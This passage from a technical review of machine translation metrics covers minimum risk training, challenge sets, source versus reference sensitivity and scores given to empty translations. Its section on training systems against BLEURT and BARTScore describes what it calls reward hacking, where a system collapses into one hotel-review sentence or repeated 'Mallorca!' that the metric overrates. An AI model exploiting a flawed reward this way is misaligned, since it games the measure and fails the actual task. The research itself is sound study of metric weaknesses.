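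All these searches look for overrated text, so they miss cases where a metric scores a translation too low. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that COMET and BLEURT often penalize word substitutions in a translation more than human judges would.

### Changing the system: minimum risk training

Translation systems normally learn to reproduce human translations word by word. Minimum risk training (MRT), which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed for neural systems, adjusts the system to do well on a metric instead. It minimises

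R(θ) = Σ_{(x, r)} Σ_{h ∈ S(x)} P(h | x; θ) Δ(h, r)

θ stands for the system's parameters, r for the reference, and Δ for a loss that is small when the metric's score is high. The inner sum should cover every possible translation of x, but that is impossible to compute. In practice, S(x) is a small set of candidates from the system, and their probabilities P are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a sentence has three candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and metric scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.65. Training makes the two candidates above this average more probable and the one below it less probable, so the system's next candidates will be more like the high scorers. If the candidate with 0.9 is a bad translation that the metric overrates, each repetition of this step moves the system further towards it. In work on language models, this kind of failure is called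 reward hacking.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to compare six metrics: BLEU, COMET, UniTE, BLEURT, BERTScore and BARTScore. BLEURT reads only the hypothesis and the reference. BERTScore and BARTScore are not trained on ratings. BERTScore compares the word vectors of the hypothesis and the reference, while BARTScore is the log-probability that the language model BART gives one text when it has another as input. The team tested UniTE with and without the source.

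They trained ordinary systems between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued training each system with MRT on one metric at a time, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. The scores for English into German changed as follows. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that a positive score became negative.

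| Metric optimised | Its own score | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100.0% | −574.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |

### One hotel review for every sentence

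Training the system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 14.96 per cent, but its output shared almost no words with the references. It translated most source texts as a clumsy German hotel review that starts by praising the location and the staff. The most frequent version appeared 689 times among the 3,003 test outputs, and the second most frequent, which differs by one capital letter, appeared 386 times. Together they make up 36 per cent of the output.

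Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the output by its entropy, which would be 11.55 bits if all 3,003 outputs were different. The human references reach this value. The output of the system trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as 96 equally frequent sentences.

BLEURT scored the review 0.8693 against the reference "123", 0.8970 against the letter "a", and 0.8341 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal adversarial translation, meaning one that scores highly whatever the reference. These three scores alone don't establish that, because BLEURT wasn't trained on references like these. The test-set average is better evidence, because a system that mostly produced hotel reviews scored higher against ordinary German references than the genuine translation system it replaced.

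BARTScore failed more crudely. The two most frequent outputs of the German-to-English model trained with it, which appeared 141 and 137 times, repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

The two failures did not affect all translation directions equally. Training on BARTScore ruined the translations in five of the six directions, with Finnish to English as the exception. Training on BLEURT ruined translations into German and Chinese, where BLEU fell by 96.8 per cent, and partly ruined those into Finnish, where it fell by 51.2 per cent. In the three directions into English, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU by 7 per cent at most, and COMET and UniTE scores rose.

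### When a fall in BLEU means little

A drop in BLEU alone is not enough to infer a collapse. BLEU also falls when a system produces an equally good translation in different words, and training on a metric that scores meaning does not reward keeping the reference's wording.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translation systems using an earlier version of BLEURT as the reward. For Japanese-to-English translation, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75, but human raters judged the new output better on adequacy (whether the translation has the right meaning) in 26 per cent of comparisons and worse in 29 per cent, with ties in the rest. On coverage (whether anything is missing), they judged it better in 22 per cent and worse in 20 per cent.

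Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations, from all four of their language pairs, for which BLEURT had risen and BLEU had fallen sharply. They judged 25 to be better than before and 5 to be worse. Together with the rating study, this shows that a loss of 8 BLEU points can leave quality roughly unchanged. It doesn't prove an improvement, because the rating study had only 50 sentences per language pair and its raters worked mainly from the reference.

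A collapse into a single hotel review is easy to identify as a failure, because COMET, UniTE and BERTScore all fell steeply too and anyone can see the problem in the output. The results for UniTE are harder to judge. From English into German, BLEU fell from 28.4 to 17.3 when UniTE had both source and reference, and to 19.4 when it had only the reference. The other metrics moved much less. Yan and colleagues report no human ratings, so these systems may have become worse or may only have moved away from the reference's wording.

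The change in BLEU in all six directions gives no sign that the source generally protects against output unrelated to it.

| Direction | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, source and reference |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | −31.7% | −39.1% |
| English to Chinese | −10.5% | −12.6% |
| English to Finnish | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| German to English | −16.6% | −9.6% |
| Chinese to English | −12.1% | −8.8% |
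| Finnish to English | −10.5% | −6.3% |

Adding the source was associated with a larger fall in BLEU in every translation direction from English and a smaller fall in every direction into English. COMET scores for the same systems follow the same pattern, so the difference is probably not specific to BLEU. But each cell has only one result and the difference is unexplained, so it provides little evidence about how UniTE uses the source.

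### Why universal translations exist

Yan and colleagues propose a separate cause for each metric. For BLEURT, they blame the training data. The English–German corpus used to train their translation system contains many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". Such text was therefore already fairly probable, so it appeared among the candidates and MRT could reinforce it.

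It does not explain why BLEURT rates the text so highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data, much of it synthetic, came from similar corpora and so has the same bias. They did not examine that data or retrain BLEURT without hotel reviews, so this remains a conjecture. Their results also suggest that the corpus alone is not a sufficient cause, because the German-to-English system learned from the same reviews and training it on BLEURT did no visible damage. Something about how BLEURT handles German must contribute, although the two runs also differed in length. BLEURT's score peaked after 100 training steps for the system translating into English and after 5,750 for the one translating into German.

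The proposed cause of BARTScore's failure is its design. The metric treats the probability of a text as a sign of its quality, and language models assign high probability to repeated simple words. This explanation has better support, because the failure appeared with three different corpora and He and colleagues independently report that every variant of BARTScore fails a test with repeated text. Yan and colleagues found a related flaw in a variant that scores only the probability of the reference given the hypothesis. A system could add certain endings to a correct translation without lowering its score.

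But text does not earn a high score from translation metrics just because it is easy to generate. He and colleagues also strung together common word sequences at random. These strings scored highly on metrics based on probability alone, but not on the translation metrics they tested, including BARTScore, probably because the strings had so little to do with the source or reference.

### Two remedies

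Both remedies that Yan and colleagues tried add information about individual words, and they tested both only from English into German, with BLEURT as the metric to repair. One mixes MRT with ordinary training on human translations:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

L_NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is large when the system gives the words of the human translation a low probability, so a system that produces a hotel review for an unrelated source is penalised. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores from the learned metrics rose while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Stopping MRT before the collapse gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

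The other remedy trains on two metrics at once. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT eliminated the collapse, and COMET and UniTE gave clearly higher scores than before training. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent. In both cases the entropy of the output returned to 11.55 bits.

This is because a text that exploits a flaw in one metric gains little if the other scores it badly. Jon and Bojar saw the same effect in their genetic search. When they optimised BLEU and both versions of COMET together, without access to the human reference, UniTE scored 62 per cent of sentences higher than the system's normal output and 35 per cent lower.

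Neither result shows how good the translations are. The entropy shows only that they differ from one another. The rise in COMET is weak evidence of quality when COMET was part of the reward, which is a form of what researchers now call metric interference. UniTE uses the same underlying language model as COMET, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics that share a language model tend to move together in training. They also acknowledge that their method cannot detect a flaw common to all the metrics.

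### What later metrics changed

These failures were found in BLEURT-20, a 2022 UniTE model and the COMET models of 2020 and 2021. According to *Remedy-R* (2025), the later metrics xCOMET and MetricX-24 were trained partly on synthetic examples of empty and hallucinated translations. A hotel review offered as the translation of an unrelated source is such a hallucination, so this training should lower its score, but the examples cannot cover every bad translation that an optimiser might find.

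Numbers and names seem to have remained difficult for longer. *COMET-poly* (2025) reports that giving a version of COMET an additional translation of the same source helped it detect wrong numbers.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, took translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean and replaced the names in each reference with others, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A metric should then give the hypothesis a lower score, but UniTE gave a higher one in 65 per cent of cases, the largest xCOMET in 27 per cent and the largest MetricX-24 in 23 per cent. These results suggest progress, although putting an error in the reference does not test a metric in the same way as putting one in the hypothesis.

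The absolute rates may also be misleading. The character-overlap metric chrF gave a higher score with the altered reference in 98 per cent of cases, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Replacing a few names could hardly bring a reference that much closer to an unchanged hypothesis, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways.

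## Whether metrics use the source when a reference is present

COMET, xCOMET and MetricX can all take a source and a reference together, but one of the two may have little effect on the score. Agreement with human ratings cannot show whether a metric uses both, because ordinary references match their sources. Researchers therefore need cases in which the two texts provide different information.

### Items that only the source can decide

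A challenge set tests whether a metric notices particular kinds of error. In *ACES* (2022), Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou assembled 36,476 items covering 68 phenomena and 146 language pairs. Each item has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. They took the sentences from datasets outside WMT to avoid text that the metrics had seen in training.

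In several of the sets, the source resolves an ambiguity in the reference. The German source "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin" makes clear that the baker is a woman, but the reference is only "The manager fired the baker". The metric has to score "The manager fired the female baker" above "The manager fired the male baker". Both candidates differ from the reference by one added word, so the correct one can be identified only from the source.

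Amrhein and colleagues built these items from WinoMT, a set of English sentences for measuring gender bias in translation. They cut the clause that revealed the person's gender, added "female" or "male", and translated the sentences into German, French or Italian with Google Translate. They deleted any word for "female" or "male" from the output, so that only the grammar showed the gender, and kept a sentence only if a script recognised the right gender in both the female and male versions.

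A metric that ignores the source gives each candidate the same score whether the German has "Bäckerin" or "Bäcker". It therefore gets one of the two items wrong, and its accuracy over many such pairs is 50 per cent, however strongly it favours one gender.

Another set uses words with two senses. In one example, the source is "Was heisst 'Brühe'?", the reference is "What does 'stock' mean?", and the candidates ask about "vegetable stock" and "penny stock". Amrhein and colleagues put every word into the same question because a natural English sentence might have given the sense away. They also recorded which sense is more common, since a metric could do well on half the items by always favouring it. In a further set, the reference contains "since", which can refer to time or to a reason, and the French or German source allows only one of these meanings.

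A metric that uses the source can still fail these items if its German is too weak to represent that "-in" marks a woman or that "Brühe" is broth. A pair of sets based on common sense better separates weak German from ignoring the source. In one example, the reference says that the air in a house is cooler than in an apartment. Both candidates add a broken air conditioner as the reason, but one sensibly places it in the apartment and the other places it in the house. The two sets have the same candidates and the same reference, which omits the reason, and differ only in whether the source includes it. If a metric does better when the source includes the reason, the improvement must come from the source.

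Amrhein and colleagues concluded that developers should give more weight to the source and less to word overlap between hypothesis and reference. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues extended the evaluation to 47 metrics in 2025. They found, according to *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026), that reference-based metrics often failed to use information in the source and that superficial similarity to the reference could mislead them.

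### When the wrong translation has the right words

ACES tests this effect of similarity directly, using wrong names and numbers at three levels of difficulty. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the incorrect translation replaces "Madonna" with "Garza".

At the easiest level, the two translations differ only in the name. The 2021 WMT test was built this way, and most neural metrics had little trouble with wrong numbers in it. At the middle level, the incorrect translation is the reference with the name changed, and the good one is worded differently but stays close to the reference. At the hardest level, the good translation is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". It shares only 6 of the reference's 11 words, while the translation with "Garza" shares 10.

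A metric that detects the wrong name at the easiest level may still fail at the hardest if it deducts less for the name than it adds for ten matching words. Amrhein and Sennrich had found that COMET makes such small deductions for wrong names and numbers. The ACES team introduced the three levels because they considered the 2021 test too simple.

Another set swaps facts without changing the vocabulary. The source and reference describe a man who spoke for an organisation in Toronto in 1924, in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936. The incorrect translation keeps almost all the reference's words but swaps Oslo and Zurich, while the good translation lists the years first and then the cities. The reference contains everything a metric needs to find this error, so a metric that misses it is comparing the translation with the reference too crudely. This is a different weakness from neglecting the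 source, although both favour a wrong translation that looks like the reference.

For some errors from real systems, Amrhein and colleagues wrote two versions of the good translation. In a sentence about a feathered dinosaur, for example, a system wrote "crumbs" where the reference has "claws". One corrected version uses "claws" and the other "talons". If a metric passes the item with "claws" but fails it with "talons", it is rewarding the matching word rather than the correct meaning.

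### Tracing the score back to words

Attribution methods use a metric's internal computations to give each word piece of the hypothesis a number for its importance to the score. In *The Inside Story*, Rei and colleagues compared these numbers from several methods with errors that professional translators had marked in WMT 2021 translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word piece gets a higher number than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

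One method, embedding alignment, matches the vector of each word piece in the hypothesis to the most similar vector in the source, the reference or both. A word piece with no similar match is probably part of an error. A second method multiplies the encoder's attention weights by the size of the gradients, which measure how much a small change would affect the score. The table gives the average AUC over the three translation directions.

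| Metric and method | Source | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, embedding alignment | 0.614 | 0.679 | 0.669 |
| UniTE, attention and gradients | 0.660 | 0.684 | 0.693 |

For COMET, adding the source to the reference made the explanation slightly worse, and no other method had a higher average. Rei and colleagues therefore suggest that reference-based metrics may sometimes largely ignore the source.

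The evidence for this is weak. Embedding alignment uses vectors from COMET's encoder, but not the regression layer that turns them into a score. It can show that errors are easier to find by comparing two texts in the same language, which is unsurprising, but it cannot show that the score depends on that comparison. Rei and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not examine how COMET combines its sentence vectors. The lead is also narrow. The method based on attention and gradients had a higher AUC for German and Russian, and the combination of source and reference was ahead by 0.001 for Chinese to English.

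Rei and colleagues found contrary evidence in an experiment limited to Chinese-to-English translation. They inserted wrong numbers, wrong names, negations and invented content into correct translations. UniTE's explanations were about equally good with and without the source for every error type except wrong numbers, where the source helped a lot. An input can therefore matter for one kind of error but have little effect on an average over all of them.

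### Replacing one text at a time

Gain and colleagues replaced one part of the input at a time, as Elazar and colleagues did in their swap test for language inference, and measured the effect on the score itself.

They took a source s_i, its reference r_i and its good translation g_i from ACES, and calculated the metric's score M(s_i, g_i, r_i). They then drew another example j at random from the same translation direction. First they exchanged only the source for s_j and scored the translation again. Then they restored the source and exchanged only the reference for r_j. The translation stayed the same throughout. Source sensitivity and reference sensitivity are the two drops in the score:

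Δ_src(i) = M(s_i, g_i, r_i) − M(s_j, g_i, r_i)

Δ_ref(i) = M(s_i, g_i, r_i) − M(s_i, g_i, r_j)

For MetricX, where a lower score means a better translation, they reversed the order of subtraction. They report the mean of Δ_ref divided by the mean of Δ_src. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, a wrong reference worsens the score more than a wrong source does. They also counted how often this was true of individual examples.

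They tested COMET, xCOMET-XXL (the largest xCOMET) and the Hybrid-XL version of MetricX-24 on 6,902 examples in 14 translation directions, eight into English and six out of it.

| | COMET | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with matching texts | 0.8816 | 0.8456 | 3.23 |
| Score with wrong source | 0.8399 | 0.4381 | 12.47 |
| Score with wrong reference | 0.4462 | 0.2356 | 15.59 |
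| Source sensitivity | 0.0417 | 0.4075 | 9.24 |
| Reference sensitivity | 0.4354 | 0.6100 | 12.36 |
| Ratio | 10.43 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Examples with larger reference sensitivity | 99.5% | 96.2% | 74.9% |

A wrong source lowered COMET's score in 98 per cent of the examples, so the metric does not ignore the source entirely. But the score fell by only 0.04 on average, even though the translation had nothing to do with that source. A wrong reference lowered the score about ten times as much, even though the translation was still good. The ratio was at least 8 in every language direction.

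xCOMET-XXL lost nearly half its score when the source was wrong. Part of its remaining asymmetry follows from the fixed weights with which xCOMET combines its runs. A wrong source cannot affect the run that has only the reference, which accounts for 1/3 of the final score, so at most 2/3 can change. A wrong reference cannot affect the run that has only the source, which accounts for 1/9, so up to 8/9 can change. If all the parts started at the same value and every part that could change fell to zero, the ratio would be 8/9 divided by 2/3, or 1.33. The measured ratio of 1.50 is not far above that. To this extent, the larger effect of the reference reflects a decision by xCOMET's designers and needs no shortcut learned in training to explain it.

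### MetricX and the position of English

The overall ratio for MetricX conceals a difference between translation into and out of English that the other two metrics barely show.

| Metric | Ratio into English | Ratio out of English |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 11.19 | 9.47 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 1.68 | 0.99 |

In translation out of English, a wrong source and a wrong reference affected MetricX about equally, and the reference had the larger effect in only 47 per cent of examples. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, which would fit its training, since several of its MQM datasets have English as the source language. Consistent with this, both effects were larger on average when the text was in English, at 10.8 points compared with 8.1 for a wrong source and 13.6 compared with 10.7 for a wrong reference.

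However, the experiment cannot confirm the explanation, as Gain and colleagues acknowledge. In all 14 directions either the source or the reference is in English, so the effect of a text's language cannot be separated from the effect of its role. A test on German to French, for example, would separate them. English also cannot fully explain the results, because the ratio was 0.80 for English to German but 1.70 for English to Russian.

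Some of this variation may come from the test items. All three metrics reacted least to a wrong source for Italian to English, among directions into English, and for English to Russian, among directions out of English. The metrics differ in design and training, so the shared pattern suggests a cause in the examples. Some ACES sets consist of sentences built on a template, such as those about managers and bakers. A wrong source drawn at random from such a set might differ from the right one by only a few words, and a small drop in the score would then be appropriate.

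### How much the ratios prove

Unrelated references occur in ordinary use only through mistakes in preparing the data, and the human ratings used to train metrics contain few if any examples of them. Training therefore does little to determine how a metric handles such inputs. This makes the drop in score weak evidence of how the metric behaves in the more common case, where the reference is correct but worded differently from the hypothesis.

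It is also unclear how even a careful human judge should score a translation when the texts conflict. If the translation matches the reference but the source is about something else, the judge may suspect that someone attached the wrong source, and rate the translation by the reference. This could excuse COMET's small deduction. But the same reasoning applies when the translation matches the source and the reference is about something else, so both deductions should be small and similar in size, whereas COMET's differ by a factor of ten.

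A better defence of giving the reference more weight than the source is that these networks compare texts more easily within one language than across languages. A mismatch with the reference is therefore more reliable evidence of an error than a mismatch with the source, and giving references more weight makes the predictions more accurate as long as the references are correct.

The ratio does not measure how many errors a metric makes. A QE metric never receives the reference, so its ratio is zero even if its scores are useless. A strong reaction to a random source also does not show that a metric understands the source, a limitation the swap test shares. For this reason, Gain and colleagues warn against simply maximising source sensitivity.

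COMET's score of 0.84 with the wrong source is stronger evidence than its ratio that it makes little use of the source. A sentence that translates a different source is a failed translation, and a metric that used the source would score it near the bottom of the scale. The score may be high partly because the good translations in ACES are often close to the reference, in some sets differing from it by only a word or two. Repeating the test on freer translations would show whether COMET relies more on the source when the reference is a poorer match.

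Such a high score does harm only if the reference doesn't reveal the error. This can happen when the reference is wrong or ambiguous, or belongs to another sentence. For example, a developer who filters a corpus with a reference-based metric could keep misaligned sentence pairs because the two target-language texts match.

### The dispute over references

Gain and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their test alone supports. They define adequacy as how well a translation preserves the meaning of its source, including any ambiguity. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. The target language's grammar may force a translator to choose one reading, or the translator may simply prefer it. A hypothesis with the other reading is just as faithful to the source, but it does not match the reference.

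They therefore distinguish source access, where a metric receives the source, from source grounding, where the source determines how the metric scores adequacy, especially when source and reference conflict. They want researchers to treat QE as the primary way to measure adequacy, rather than a substitute when there is no reference, and to use references only as additional evidence.

The definition is hard to dispute, but it does not determine which evidence gives the most accurate estimate. A professional translator read the source before writing the reference, so comparing a translation with the reference is an indirect way of comparing it with the source. If a metric makes many mistakes when comparing texts across languages but few within one language, using the reference may give a better estimate of adequacy. Which evidence is better then depends on how often a reference causes the metric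 to score a translation wrongly, compared with how often the metric does so without a reference.

Research has not settled how much references mislead human raters either. Gain and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Fomicheva and Specia that found the reference influenced raters who could not see the source. They also cite a 2017 re-examination by Ma and colleagues that found no significant evidence of this influence.

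*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how well metrics agreed with human ratings for 14 language pairs that had references. The segment-level measure was based on whether metrics and human ratings ordered pairs of translations the same way, with credit for ties. The system-level measure was similar but also accounted for the certainty of each difference between two systems.

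| Metric | Reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |

MetricX-25 and TASER, a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both agreed better with the raters when they had a reference. At the segment level, YiSi-1 (which compares the word vectors of hypothesis and reference), chrF and BERTScore had the highest agreement of all, although none of them uses the source or learns from human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and note that the texts were longer and more difficult than in earlier years and the languages more varied, but they do not claim to have explained it.

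The benefit of references is smaller than the table suggests. The TASER comparison is doubtful because the version for use with references also did better in the two language pairs where no references existed. Averaged over both levels, its lead was 0.032 both in those pairs and in the pairs with references, so the two versions must differ in something other than the reference.

MetricX-25's advantage at the system level depends on which translation systems are included. Developers had tuned some of them on automatic metrics, and when Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, the gap between the versions with and without a reference shrank from 0.046 to 0.002. They report no such recalculation for the segment-level advantage of 0.015, which is a real benefit in so large a test but amounts to about 15 more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000.

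### When the reference is poor

The value of a reference depends on its quality, and human translations are no longer always the best ones available. In three of the WMT25 language pairs (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), raters placed the reference in the middle of the ranking, below several machine translation systems. In five other pairs, they ranked it above every system.

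Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average system-level agreement in the two groups. Agreement was lower with the weaker references, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET. Several language models that scored translations without a reference did better in the group with weaker references, by up to 0.201.

The two groups also differ in language. Russian, Chinese and German have plenty of training data, while the group with strong references includes Icelandic and Estonian. The language models' gains may therefore have little to do with references. The losses of YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU are more convincing, because they occurred in languages that should, if anything, be easier for automatic tools.

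COMET's smaller loss looks like a benefit of having the source as input. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, provide a reason to consider another explanation. They studied Prism, a metric that never uses the source when it scores. Prism is a translation model for 39 languages that treats evaluation as paraphrasing. It calculates how probable the hypothesis is as a "translation" of the reference, and the reverse, and averages the two:

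S(h | r) = (1/|h|) Σ_t log p(h_t | h_1, …, h_{t−1}, r)

Prism(h, r) = ½ S(h | r) + ½ S(r | h)

Here h_t is the word piece at position t of the hypothesis, and |h| is the number of word pieces. The original Prism learned only from translated text. Vamvas and colleagues continued its training with pairs of translations that the same professional rater had scored differently, until the better translation of each pair had the higher S by a margin of 0.1 in both directions. They mixed in ordinary training on sources and their references.

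They then evaluated Prism before and after this training, first using the usual human references and then using machine translations in which raters had found no errors. These translations tend to be more literal. For "even in fresh air", the human reference has the German for "outdoors", while the machine translation has the German for "in the fresh air". The segment-level figures below are Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, and the system-level figures are the percentage of system pairs ranked correctly.

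| Metric | Segment, human references | Segment, machine references | System, human references | System, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15.7 | 12.6 | 74.1 | 61.4 |
| Prism | 21.8 | 20.8 | 77.0 | 64.0 |
| Prism trained on ratings | 25.1 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| COMET | 28.3 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |

Training on human ratings made Prism more tolerant of machine-translated references. The effect is small at the segment level, where the loss fell from 1.0 to 0.6. It is larger at the system level, but the figures there are noisy, and both versions lost about a quarter of their accuracy in English to Russian. Still, the direction is the same at both levels. Prism scores without the source, so a metric can evidently gain some of this tolerance without using the source.

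This limits what the replacement test can show about the harm references do. Gain and colleagues worry that a metric will penalise valid translations for differing from the reference. COMET's score drops sharply when the reference is about something else, yet an earlier version of COMET ranked translations almost as well with a differently worded reference as with the usual one. But tolerating differences in wording does not help when a reference has the wrong meaning. Vamvas and colleagues used only references in which raters had found no error, so their results do not cover that case.

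### Language models as judges

A prompted language model can also receive the source, the reference or both. Huang and colleagues compared these options in 2024, and Gain and colleagues summarise the results. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the translation and the reference. Adding the source lowered this to 0.876 and also reduced agreement on individual segments. Several open models behaved similarly, even after training for the task.

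Huang and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which divide the total improvement among the inputs by averaging the gain from adding each one first and from adding it after the others. The reference generally had a much larger value than the source.

These results suggest that the models were much better at comparing two texts in one language than at comparing texts across languages. Gain and colleagues argue that this does not justify dropping the source, because doing so would adapt the evaluation to the model's weakness and remove the only text that can reveal an error in the reference. Their objection is sound when such errors are likely. If the references are reliable and the aim is only to rank systems, the higher accuracy is a reasonable argument for leaving the source out, although a difference of 0.015 is weak evidence for a general rule.

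Newer models may also have less of this weakness. In the WMT25 results, GPT-4.1, which did not see a reference, had the highest system-level agreement of all the metrics, just ahead of TASER, which did see one. At the segment level, however, GPT-4.1 was well behind chrF.

Removing the reference does not guarantee that a judge uses the source. Gain and colleagues point out that a language model may rely on how fluent or plausible a translation sounds, and that even strong models in Huang and colleagues' experiments missed obvious errors that checking the source would have revealed. Gain and colleagues suggest having the model assess the translation against the source before it receives the reference. For trained metrics, they propose separate scores for agreement with the source and with the reference, or training in which the reference is sometimes missing or wrong. They did not test these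 designs and caution that none is certain to work.

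## Scores for empty, wrong-language and re-scripted text

Challenge sets such as ACES test mistakes in otherwise normal translations. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj et al., 2022) does the same with controlled edits, so researchers can attribute a change in score to one known kind of damage. Salvin and Hingmire (2026) note in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* that all of DEMETR's edits stay within a single script.

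Translation systems can return an empty string or write fluently in the wrong language. Other texts are good but look unusual, such as Hindi in Latin letters. The ratings used to train the metrics contain few examples of any of these.

The harm a bad score does depends on how the score is used, and a metric can fail at one use but still work for others. A developer who discards every translation below a threshold needs the absolute scores to be right. A developer choosing between two translations of the same sentence only needs the metric to rank them correctly. Comparing a Hindi system with a Malayalam one, or a new result with a published one, requires scores on a common scale.

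### Empty translations

Zouhar and colleagues used the 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi to score empty lines in place of translations of the WMT23 test set. For comparison, they scored the output of Online-A, a system that took part in WMT23, and human-written sentences from the previous year's references, which were fluent but unrelated to the source. They also scored these sentences with their words shuffled. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

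| Hypothesis | COMET, English to German | COMET, German to English | CometKiwi, English to German | CometKiwi, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-A | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty line | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

Under the DA guidelines, an empty translation should score 0. COMET's scores of about a third are less alarming than they look, because COMET rarely gives scores near 0 and even shuffled nonsense gets about a quarter. CometKiwi's score of 0.537 is a more serious problem.

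Across 12,861 segments in eight translation directions, COMET scored the empty line above Online-A's translation only 21 times and CometKiwi only 25 times, and some of those translations may have been very poor. The effect on a system's average is also small. If Online-A had returned nothing for one German segment in a hundred, its COMET average would have fallen by about 0.005, compared with 0.008 if empty lines counted as 0.

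The scores also varied with the source, even though an empty line is equally wrong for every source. Given an empty hypothesis, CometKiwi has only the source to score, much as in a partial-input baseline. Zouhar and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign that the metrics have learned how difficult each source is. This is plausible, but an empty input is so unlike the training data that the scores may vary for other reasons. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of every empty line to 0 before averaging.

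A system in the WMT23 test returned an empty string for 14 Hebrew-to-English segments. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) lists how the metrics in that year's task scored these empty strings.

| Metric | Average score for the empty strings | Range of scores on the news texts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| GEMBA-MQM | −25 | −25 to 0 |
| MetricX-23 | −25.6 | −25.6 to 0.2 |
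| CometKiwi | 0.647 | 0.261 to 0.902 |
| COMET | 0.796 | 0.287 to 0.995 |
| xCOMET ensemble | 0.917 | 0.291 to 0.994 |
| MaTESe | 0 | −25 to 0 |

MaTESe, which detects error spans, gave its best possible score to all 14 empty strings. The source and the reference were each a single full stop every time, so the 14 items amount to one test. The high score is defensible here because leaving out a full stop is a small fault.

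*MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024), the next edition of the challenge set, varied how much text was missing. For English to German, it paired an empty hypothesis with each of ten punctuation marks or other characters, ten words, ten phrases and ten longer texts. COMET's scores fell as the missing text got longer, which is reasonable. MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave empty strings middling to high scores, even though, according to *Remedy-R*, their training had included synthetic examples of empty translations. GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model, usually gave its lowest score but occasionally its highest.

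*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) repeated the test for Japanese to Chinese with that year's metrics. UvA-MT, which is the average probability that a Gemma 3 language model assigns to the words of the translation, gave the empty strings very low scores. mr7.2.1, which prompts a larger Gemma 3 model to grade the translation, also gave mostly very low scores, but it put some of the empty translations of longer texts in the top half of its range. MetricX-25 scored the empty strings around the middle of its range.

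MetricX therefore has not improved steadily. Its scores were near the bottom in 2023, middling to high in 2024 and middling in 2025. This is only a rough comparison because the items and languages changed each year.

Such mistakes could affect which systems people evaluate. The WMT24 organisers used a version of MetricX-23 and a version of CometKiwi to decide which systems humans would rate, and Knowles and colleagues object that metrics closely related to both had failed their tests. The objection is stronger for CometKiwi, since MetricX-23 itself gave the 2023 empty strings nearly its lowest score.

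### Text produced from an empty source

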